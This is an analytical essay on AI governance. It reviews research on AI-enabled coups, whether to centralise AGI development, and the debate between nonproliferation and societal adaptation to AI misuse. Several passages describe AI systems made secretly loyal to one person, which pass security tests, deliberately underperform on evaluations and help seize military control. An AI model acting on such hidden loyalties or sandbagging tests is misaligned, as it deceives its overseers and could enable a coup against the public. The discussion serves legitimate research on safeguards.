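Sufficiently advanced AI would make coup leaders less dependent on soldiers and officials. They wouldn't have to persuade any soldiers if they commanded military robots, and they could use AI workers to replace officials who go on strike. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with 10% of an automated army if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

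There could also be a great many AI workers. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing as efficiently as the brain does, the number of human-level workers the company could run would lie between

10^23 / 10^17 = 1 million

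and

10^23 / 10^13 = 10 billion.

The range is too wide to be much use for predicting 2030, but even a million AI workers that work around the clock and never leak to journalists would be very useful to someone planning a coup.

Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He points out that the weapons need soldiers to operate them, and that a country buys from several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a developer whose AI made all the weapons would not need to collude with other manufacturers.

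### Loyalty and access

One of the three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is singular loyalty, where an institution's AI workers openly obey its leader. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, just as soldiers do, and a war scare might lead the military to deploy them before anyone had decided when they should refuse an order.

Another danger is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the public or its customers while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company could order the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and those systems could make their successors loyal to him too. Eventually an army might buy a descendant that passes every security test and then obeys him in a coup.

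The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Of the risk factors, it depends most directly on how quickly capabilities spread. It also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because an auditor whose AI is far weaker than the developer's may miss what the developer's AI has hidden.

### From a lead to control of force

The path from a technical lead to a coup has four steps.

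1. One AI project gets well ahead of the others.
2. It keeps its best systems to itself.
3. A few people inside the project gain control of those systems.
4. They use the systems to gain control of military force.

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier AI projects to fall, partly because of cost. They say frontier development costs are growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, and cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the leading projects to keep their work from terrorists and rival states, which could give the merged project a lead of many years.

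The most dramatic possibility is that AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would produce three years of progress at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The leader could widen the gap by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or hacking their training runs.

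The evidence for a shrinking field is otherwise fairly weak, and Davidson and colleagues list some of the counterevidence themselves. In a data set of the most expensive models, they count four groups between 2000 and 2020 but more than twenty after 2020. They also note that followers benefit from the falling cost of training. Open-weight models were still only months behind the best public systems in 2026, so rising costs alone don't seem to have produced a runaway leader. The first step therefore depends mostly on a sudden acceleration or a government merger.

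It is easier to believe that companies will withhold their best systems, because they already do so for months at a time. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still hadn't released it when the coup report came out the following April. Developers will have good reasons to hold dangerous capabilities back for longer. For example, a company that withholds a powerful hacking system to keep it from criminals will also be the only company that has it.

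Access may then narrow inside the company. Many employees can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, but a company that fears leaks may stop this. Once AI systems can do the research, human researchers also no longer need access for their work. The chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal risk, and a head of state could demand it, citing national security. Senior leaders also decide who gets computing power, and the same model can perform much better with more computing power for each task.

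Outsiders might not know any of this had happened. Davidson and colleagues found no legal requirement in 2025 to disclose what internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests. The public could have an AI system only slightly behind the best one announced, while a few executives used a much stronger one.

The last step is control of force, and the report describes four routes to it. Military robots might obey one leader because their command structure was badly designed. They might be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Someone far better at hacking than everyone else might disable some robots and seize others. Or a group might secretly build its own robot army in automated factories, using AI to design the weapons so that no human engineer could raise the alarm. All but the last route require the state to have already automated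 part of its military.

Davidson and colleagues combine several of these dangers in a fictional example. The US government merges its AI projects under a Dr. Reeves, who replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, he has these systems build loyalty to himself into every new system. Nobody outside the project can detect this loyalty, because no other organisation has comparable AI. When the president later escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

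In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a president with openly loyal military robots could stage a coup without any special access to AI. He finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal machines in the army. The most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on how to bring such machines into the army. The alternative is to build a secret army, which would work only if superintelligent AI could achieve a great deal with a few factories.

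This limits what faster diffusion can do. If every citizen had a copy of the president's AI, they would get good advice on resisting him, but they couldn't install their copies in his robots. However widely AI has spread, a country that wants to avoid this kind of coup has to control what the robots will obey.

### Sharing with several parties

Davidson and colleagues recommend giving frontier capabilities to several independent parties so that no single group has exclusive access. Making every capability public would reduce exclusive access the most, but they think some, such as weapons research, are too dangerous to release. They would give those to a limited set of trusted outsiders and have several parties monitor how each outsider uses them.

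Davidson and colleagues argue that who should get an AI capability depends on what it does. They would keep military research away from the public and have several government bodies oversee it. Hacking ability would go first to people who secure critical systems, including those of AI developers and the military, and spread more widely once the worst flaws were patched. Employees and auditors would get AI that can do AI research, since they would need it to detect sophisticated secret loyalties. Strategic and political skills would usually be public. If that proved too dangerous, they would be shared with groups such as board members, auditors, representatives of every political party, and foreign governments.

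This is very different from releasing open weights, because a developer can give a legislator access without giving it to a terrorist. The five-step argument assumes the same delay for everybody, but the delay can be zero for a parliamentary committee and several years for the general public. If so, society can gain considerable protection against a coup with a fairly small increase in the risk of misuse.

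The protection is also weaker than open weights would give, because a developer can cut off its overseers when they become inconvenient, and someone has to choose the trusted parties. Davidson and colleagues want those parties to get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. They also warn that equal access to a model may not help if one side has most of the computing power.

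Davidson and colleagues point out that a shared model could also be secretly loyal, helping its master fully while giving everyone else poor work or misleading advice. A congressional committee that relied on such a model to investigate its developer might be worse off than one with no AI. The committee would be safer with a second model from an independent developer.

Davidson thinks two separate laboratories would provide much of the benefit. Their AI systems could audit each other for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's system operate a robot while another company's system had the power to shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. This is encouraging for anyone who also wants an agreement on safety, because two or three developers are enough to check one another, whereas an agreement among hundreds would be hopeless.

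Another option is to let nobody use a capability, which prevents both misuse and coups as long as the safeguards work. But if one person gets around them, that person has the exclusive access the policy was supposed to prevent. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026 was an early practical test of who should get a dangerous capability first.

### One Western project or several

The same concerns bear on whether the West should centralise AGI development into a single project or have several. Davidson and Hadshar compare the two options. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the projects or shutting down all but the leader, and "Western" to mean mostly American. The table summarises their analysis.

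| Issue | Likely effect of a single project | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less racing | Regulation might reduce racing anyway, and rivals sometimes compete to be safer |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled chips might speed up the US, bureaucracy might slow it down, and China might respond by centralising too |
| Power concentration | More concentration | Power might concentrate even with several projects, and good rules might restrain a single one |
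| Information security | Unclear | A single project would have more resources for security but might attract more serious attacks |

A faster American project could make the race with China less intense, because a country with a bigger lead can slow down without falling behind when its AI becomes dangerous. But if politicians justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to slow down.

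A single project would have fewer systems to defend, so its weights would probably be harder for most thieves to steal. But China would have the resources and a stronger motive to try. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think centralising is more likely to reduce proliferation to other groups than to stop China from stealing the weights.

Davidson and Hadshar consider the overall effect of a single AI project very unclear, but their best guess is that it would be a net harm because it would concentrate power. Companies with rivals have to sell good AI to stay in business. A monopoly might promise to share its systems and respect checks and balances, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop it from breaking those promises once it was powerful enough. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a carefully designed single project could still be safer than the poorly regulated companies of 2025,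 though he would prefer several well-regulated projects to either.

Much depends on the size of the other risks. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the expected harm from AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technology outweighs that from concentrated power, though they hadn't modelled it. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) at under 10%, lower than many people's estimates. A commenter replied that either risk could outweigh the other, and that several projects are only as secure as the least secure one.

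The point about the weakest project is a serious one. Suppose that each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights to thieves. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

Merging would make a theft more likely overall only if the merged project were more than four times as likely to suffer one as each separate project. Extra attacks from China might raise the risk that much, but it isn't obvious that they would. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess depends on the US government providing or demanding good security at every project, and they say they aren't experts on this.

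Davidson tentatively ranks AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover and above terrorism with AI-designed diseases. He reasons that many people want more power, including some who already run AI companies or governments, whereas few want to kill everyone. He also thinks it is fairly easy to keep the most dangerous systems away from those few, though this might eventually require preventing open-source releases. His ranking therefore assumes that restrictions on access will mostly work. But these restrictions can help create exclusive access, so the risks of coups and terrorism are harder to rank separately than he suggests.

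Davidson and Hadshar propose two ways to stop a leading project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through its technology. One is to require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The other is to require it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

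The weight-sharing rule limits the gap in capability and lets the delay vary. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold each year, rivals receive models about a year behind, and if it grows tenfold every two months, the delay shrinks to about two months. A fixed six-month delay would leave rivals behind by a factor of about three in the slower case and a thousand in the faster one. Limiting the capability gap therefore works much better if progress suddenly accelerates. The rule still leaves copies of powerful weights with several companies, any of which might lose control of them.

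### Objections to the coup scenario

A company coup would be hard to keep secret. In the interview, Davidson imagines a company that hides a loyalty in its model, and somebody who discovers a new test five years later and runs it on a stored copy. Employees might examine the training data in the meantime. The company would also have to extend its control to hundreds of military systems while the army's contractors checked the designs for flaws. Davidson admits that this might be impossible. A president who openly demands loyal robots would avoid most of these problems.

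The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises another obstacle, which is that someone who trains an AI to deceive everyone else should worry that it is also deceiving him. Davidson replies that the company could keep its best tests secret from the model, and that many companies may release AI widely without worrying much about misalignment. He agrees that the worry would restrain executives who already took it seriously.

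Filan also asks why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop the plotters. They probably could if a competing developer were only slightly behind. Exclusive access is dangerous because it removes that competitor, while singular loyalty is dangerous because the president has legal control of machines that nobody else can reprogram. Filan's objection is a good reason to keep at least two strong developers, but it doesn't show that a robot army under one person's command would be safe.

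If AI research never accelerates sharply, a lead of a few months stays small, and courts, legislatures and rivals have time to react. If it does accelerate, the leader could build its next system before a legislature finishes debating who should have the current one. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggests preparing for this by handing work over to AI systems that follow the law and company rules, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. These systems would then already be maintaining a balance of power by the time progress became very fast.

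That seems better than relying on a committee to keep up, but people would have to agree on the rules before an emergency arose. Filan worries that AI systems that always enforce the law could make a country too rigid. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson concedes that even a nuanced version of the law might lock in too much, and that automating an army means deciding in advance whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

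When Filan asks for a probability, Davidson gives about 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and calls the number "very made up". As an illustration, he multiplies the chances of two uncertain steps, each 40%, to get 16%. He then wonders whether he should go higher, since either a company or the government might stage a coup. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the danger, but it can't be used to decide whether to accept a few percentage points more coup risk in exchange for a large reduction in some other risk.

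### Concentration without a coup

A small group could also gain power without a physical takeover. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that power is still substantially spread out today, with the richest country accounting for at most a quarter of world GDP and the largest company for less than 1%. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that growing inequality and a declining ability to understand the world could gradually put major decisions in the hands of a small elite.

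The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, describes a scenario in which Americans get richer and elections continue. The candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Sharing AI products with everyone wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because people could have excellent AI but very little say over what the oligarchs did with theirs. Hadshar is more hopeful about building AI tools that help people make sense of the world and about giving several branches of government the best systems. A court or legislature could use those systems to scrutinise a powerful executive before the executive had enough control to ignore the findings.

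## The 2025 dispute between nonproliferation and adaptation

Sharing AI with legislatures and auditors may protect a country from its own leaders, but not from terrorists who get the same AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed controls to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner replied that such controls would get harsher and less effective every year. She would rather governments used the delay before a capability spreads to prepare for its arrival.

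Toner agrees with the three about the danger but disagrees with them about what to do. She accepts that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or start an epidemic, that some people would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions.

### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues treat rivalry between great powers as a separate problem. They expect the United States and China to deter each other through "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give the other global dominance or to escape human control. Threats work less well on terrorists because they are less predictable than governments. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose limiting what these "rogue actors", a term that also covers small pariah states, can do.

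Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI capabilities may spread from one superpower to another after a short lag, but they want a very long lag before those capabilities reach anyone who might commit mass murder. They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China could watch the site by satellite and would probably attack the project before it succeeded. They also think it implausible to protect American weights from Chinese spies, because a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and removing them would cripple the companies.

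Nonproliferation has three parts. The first, compute security, means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified each chip and its buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check in person that the chips were still there. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. That is precise enough to tell whether it is in the right country, and it can switch itself off if it isn't. It could also stop working unless it regularly received fresh authorisation, or refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that fewer smuggled chips would work, not that these measures would stop all smuggling.

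Information security protects model weights and research ideas from terrorists and from employees who might leak them for ideological reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues think the public release of weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They argue that a release can't be reversed and that terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such a weapon. They want countries to agree never to release the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist.

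The last part, which they call AI security, covers models that companies offer to the public. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, interrupt the model when its internal activity resembles weapons work, check customers' identities and monitor what they do. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after verification. Every layer has holes, and the hope is that the holes don't line up. If five layers each stopped 80% of attempts independently, the share that got through all of them would be

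0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%,

or about one in 3,000. Real layers are not independent, since one clever disguise for a request may fool several of them. They also stop working if the weights get out, so they depend on information security.

Hendrycks and colleagues want technologies that favour defenders to spread widely, and would limit a technology only if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They consider restriction debatable when a technology favours attackers but the damage would be local. They would restrict AI that can help engineer diseases because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment.

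Their argument about critical infrastructure rests on what they call patch lag. A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, so a flaw in it may not last long. The software in a power station may go unpatched for years or decades, because the plant can't stop running, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment only works with the old version. Defenders have to deal with every such flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

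### Whether offence-dominant weapons justify a monopoly

The strongest argument for strict nonproliferation goes further than Hendrycks and colleagues do. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post by someone who works on AI proliferation, accepts concentrated power for the sake of safety.

1. Advanced AI will probably let people design weapons that are cheap, enormously destructive and close to impossible to defend against.
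2. Deterrence can restrain a few owners of such weapons, but it breaks down as the number of owners grows, because sooner or later one of them will be a terrorist, irrational or careless.
3. So someone has to stop most people from getting AI that can design these weapons, and has to do it before that AI becomes cheap.
4. Whoever does this must be stronger than everyone who might resist, and therefore needs a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

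The writer expects the United States and China to nationalise their leading laboratories and enforce the monopoly together, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Ordinary people could still use AI, for example to invent medicines, once the authorities had made sure it would refuse to help with bioweapons.

The post also criticises Toner's alternative of preparing for attacks. Relying on defence alone works only if society prepares for every kind of attack, because an attacker can pick the one with the weakest defences. If there were ten kinds of catastrophic weapon, and society had an independent 95% chance of being ready for each, it would have only about a 60% chance of being ready for all ten.

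The writer also claims that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, while the cost of attack grows linearly. That would be true if every combination of attacks needed its own preparations, since ten kinds of attack make 1,023 combinations. But many preparations help against several threats at once. A stockpile of masks works against respiratory diseases that nobody has identified yet, and a hospital's generator keeps running whether hackers or a storm cut the power. Attackers probably have a cost advantage in biology, but the post doesn't show that the advantage is anywhere near exponential.

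According to the post, the monopoly might be bearable because AI would make goods and services so cheap that the rulers could give everyone a very good life for a tiny fraction of their wealth. Only a few rulers would have to care about the public, and they could protect it by threatening to retaliate against colleagues who wanted to get rid of it, in the way that North Korea's nuclear weapons stop a much stronger country from imposing its will. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, another forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), adds that rulers without rivals would feel safe, and that people tend to behave better when they feel safe. It puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1–10% and describes this as low, though a 10% chance is high for something that might be permanent.

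A commenter on the first post thinks this gets human nature wrong. Powerful people may have some wish to be kind, but they also wish to dominate, and in many of them the second wish is much stronger. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political power when they became able to hurt their rulers, for instance when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. Being economically useful did not protect them, since a slave in a diamond mine is useful too. North Korea's weapons protect the regime, and its citizens have nothing similar to use against it. The commenter concludes that people who can't threaten the powerful end up subjugated, so cheap offence-dominant weapons are a good thing.

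The first half of this reply is hard to rebut. If rulers need neither the public's labour nor its soldiers, a promise of welfare payments will hold only as long as they and their successors feel generous.

The conclusion about weapons is much weaker. China had gunpowder for about a thousand years without becoming a democracy, so access to weapons can't be enough to produce one. A pathogen, unlike a rifle, threatens its user's neighbours as much as their ruler. Ordinary people need power over their rulers that doesn't let any one of them kill everyone else. Examples include votes, courts and legislatures with good AI of their own, and control over what military robots will obey.

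If the weapons in the first step exist, the post makes a good case that very few people should be able to design them, but that doesn't mean those few should be free of checks. The 2025 coup report proposes giving dangerous capabilities to several institutions that watch one another, which would keep the capabilities from the public without giving them to a single ruler. The first step is also in considerable doubt. The commenter thinks a small group may become able to harm an army or a state, but not to defeat one. If so, the added protection would hardly justify a permanent monopoly.

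### Why a fixed target gets harder to hold

Toner's main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly. She says that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. This makes it hard to prevent terrorists from using AI, which is a fixed-capability target. The aim is to deny people AI with a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. It is easier for a government to track how close developers are to human-level AI, a frontier target, because only a few organisations have the huge clusters it needs to watch.

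She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. As the number of suspects grew, inspections would become more invasive and miss more.

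*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, a regulator who inspected every training run above a certain size would have to lower the limit tenfold about every 28 months to keep catching the same ability. The paper also quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security that the full cost of reaching a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost $100,000, which a small company or a rich cult could afford.

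Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect unauthorised use to get steadily harder as each new generation of chips becomes more secure. They may be right about any one chip, but a group that needs a thousandth as much computing has far fewer chips to smuggle and may be able to use ones that nobody tracks. They also support compute security by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its performance on benchmarks. This is good evidence that whoever has the most chips will have the best models, but it is little help in estimating how many chips a terrorist will need in 2030 for an ability that was at the frontier in 2025.

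Supporters of the plan could reply that uranium controls were worth having even though they also leaked. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains why this comparison makes AI controls look more effective than they are. Countries that control uranium can act as a cartel, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China despite export controls. Developers can also partly replace chips with better algorithms, which people can copy for free. The commentary concludes that export controls give a country limited time, and that what matters is how the country uses it.

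Toner sees some use for the tools that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but she thinks they could realistically limit how many organisations can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She is pessimistic about location checks as a defence against terrorists, but more hopeful about using them to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Her argument is therefore compatible with controls on the leading developers, though it counts heavily against controls on what everyone else may eventually run at home.

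Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread of misusable AI indefinitely. The falling price matters much less to someone who only wants a delay. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, she finds that many want open releases to come a year or two later, better protection against Chinese theft, and time for defenders to prepare. They are often at least as worried about losing control of AI as about terrorists, and they expect AI to advance so quickly that restrictions would apply only briefly. She thinks they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and that this alarms people who hear it as a demand for permanent surveillance.

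### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative is to treat the delay as an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a particular dangerous capability, and ends when the capability becomes widely available:

buffer = *t*_wide − *t*_forecast

There are two ways to lengthen the time between *t*_forecast and *t*_wide. One is to make *t*_wide later through limited, targeted nonproliferation. Toner approves of developers keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to make *t*_forecast earlier through better prediction and testing. Some companies run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. If a trial provides warning six months before the first capable model appears, society gains as much time as it would from holding back the open version for six months, without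 delaying anyone's access to it.

Better forecasts therefore seem the more attractive method, at least if people act on them. Toner thought the buffer for AI that can help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. She pointed to OpenAI's own report that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

Much of what she would do with the time involves no AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to teach infrastructure operators about coming attacks, and plans for recovering from a major attack on the economy. Developers would also build the best new models into widely used defensive software before attackers had anything similar. For disease, she suggests better monitoring of outbreaks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many strains. She says she isn't an expert in either field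 and that these are only sketches.

Some people have told Toner that the frontier is the right target after all, because a defender with a newer model can always beat an attacker with an older one. She thinks this will work in some cases. But someone still has to install the newer model's fixes, and at a hospital with two technicians that may be the slowest step.

Toner acknowledges that her plan might fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances in that case. If a new dangerous capability appeared every three months and society needed two years to adapt to each, it would be adapting to eight at any time. Each buffer would probably be shorter as well.

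A buffer can also end without warning, for example if someone discovers a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. Overhauling the security of critical infrastructure might also be extremely difficult. Toner still thinks the buffer is a better focus than access restrictions, but she doesn't promise that it will prevent a catastrophe.

She also limits the argument to misuse. People have often had to adapt to criminals using new tools, but they have never had to deal with machines smarter than themselves, and she is much less confident that gradual adaptation would work if such machines escaped human control.

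### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already set out a more systematic version of adaptation. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. In its model, someone develops an AI system, the system spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy tries to change the first two of these five stages, while adaptation works on the last three.

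"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will give away a password. For avoidance, the company can make it harder to find out who its staff are. For defence, it can train them to recognise such emails and make sure that one person's password doesn't open the most sensitive files. For remedy, it can put some false documents on its servers so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen. For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup generators in hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid.

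A simple calculation shows how this relates to the speed of diffusion. Let *N* be the number of people who have a dangerous capability, *u* the chance that any one of them attacks in a given year, *s* the chance that an attack succeeds, and *D* the average damage when it does. Then

expected harm = *N* × *u* × *s* × *D*

Restrictions on access reduce *N*, avoidance reduces *u*, defence reduces *s*, and remedy reduces *D*. If society halves *u*, *s* and *D*, expected harm falls to an eighth for a given *N*. Overall, harm would still rise by 25% if the capability reached ten times as many people, but would fall by nearly 40% if it reached only five times as many. Slower diffusion and better adaptation therefore work well together. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, much as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions, and recommend that companies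 release their systems in stages to give society longer to adapt.

They are more willing than Toner to apply the idea to loss of control. Their examples include requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and giving government agencies the power to remove a harmful AI from an important role. These measures might help if institutions gradually handed too much over to AI. They would help much less against an AI that was actively trying to evade them, so Toner's caution seems right for the worst cases.

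Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to repeat three steps: identify risks, choose responses, and put them into practice while measuring whether they work. Knowing about a risk is often easier than acting on it. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which builds on their work, points out that coping and adapting can conflict. An electricity company that restores its old network after every attack is coping, but it may be delaying a redesign that would make attacks less damaging.

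*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts so far to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested", and the balance between AI's uses in attack and defence as uncertain. This is a reason to doubt any policy that assumes society will be ready on schedule.

If resilience varies, there may be no single level of capability at which releasing a model's weights becomes too dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets a threshold by comparing the exposure a release creates with how much of it society can absorb. Exposure depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it. The same model could be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable two years later, after hospitals and utilities had improved their defences. But people can download open weights from almost anywhere, so a release that a rich country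 could absorb may still do great damage in a poor one. It would be reckless to time a release by the readiness of the best-prepared country.

### What extraordinary intervention costs

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, would put even more weight on resilience. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson says they see AI as a "normal" general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Thompson agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its unpredictable dangers could force governments to make "extraordinary" rules about what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

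They describe extraordinary intervention as a matter of degree, with three marks. It restricts people because of anticipated harm rather than harm that has happened. It puts the burden on people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a policy has, the stronger its justification should be. Government testing before a model's release is fairly low on this scale, and they think it could usefully give defenders more time. They also consider export controls on chips a modest intervention.

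Kapoor and Narayanan worry that modest controls won't hold AI back for long, and that a government determined to succeed will keep adding more. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To stop public models from following so closely, a government would have to restrict open weights and even paid access, which would require a permanent licensing system for AI and perhaps for some research. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with a physical bottleneck to control. They want anyone who favours extraordinary powers over AI to say in advance where those powers would stop.

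The history of encryption supports the argument for adaptation. The American government restricted the export of encryption software, asked for built-in ways to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Keeping the controls, which the government justified on security grounds, would have made ordinary people less secure.

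Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they ended up mostly helping defenders, who could test their own systems more thoroughly than outsiders could. The same may be true of AI, although the older tools found flaws and still left attackers with a lot to do, while the newest models can build the whole attack. The two admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

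Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* summarise his and Kapoor's advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." This implies that society need not choose between concentration and misuse, because resilience would deal with the misuse that faster diffusion would otherwise bring. But resilience depends on governments to provide legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think the American federal government is bad at all three. They suggest that this is why restrictions on a few companies look so tempting. It is also a reason to doubt that their own policy would be in place before dangerous models arrived.

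The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and limited releases could also strengthen a few companies and government agencies while drawing money and attention away from better cyber infrastructure. If so, a badly designed delay would worsen power concentration and waste the extra time to prepare for proliferation. But a government can also restrict a model and pay for security upgrades at the same time.

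### A buffer of four to seven months

*The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to a chosen group of technology partners, so that they could improve their defences first. That July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that was right, the partners' head start would end between 7 August and 7 November. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos at building working attacks about five months after the announcement, so the estimate held up fairly well.

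The table gives a rough judgement of what defenders could finish in that time.

| Task | Four to seven months? | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fix known flaws in browsers and other software that updates itself | Mostly | Finding the flaws, then getting users to restart |
| Warn hospitals, utilities and small agencies, and rehearse their response | Yes | Staff time |
| Disconnect equipment that doesn't need the internet | Often | Knowing what is connected |
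| Provide backup power and ways to run equipment by hand | At some sites | Buying and installing equipment |
| Replace old control software in power and water plants | No | Plants can't stop, and some suppliers no longer exist |
| Replace the large transformers that an attack might destroy | No | Replacement can take years |
| Pass new laws and hire security staff across the public sector | Rarely | Legislatures, budgets and a shortage of experts |

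The work in the first row has to be finished before the buffer ends, because these programs run on billions of devices and an attacker with a comparable model would attack them immediately. This work includes the patching that Anthropic's partners did under Project Glasswing. The fixes also have to reach users, since an attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw.

Suppose that owners of modern software fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every month. After four months about 6% are still vulnerable, and after seven months less than 1%. Now suppose that operators of industrial systems fix half of theirs every year. After four months 79% are still vulnerable, and after seven months 67%. The three extra months protect 13% of the industrial systems and 5% of the modern ones, so longer buffers are valuable for slow sectors. But the share of industrial systems still vulnerable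 would take four years to fall to 6%, and no developer is likely to hold back a model for that long while its competitors catch up.

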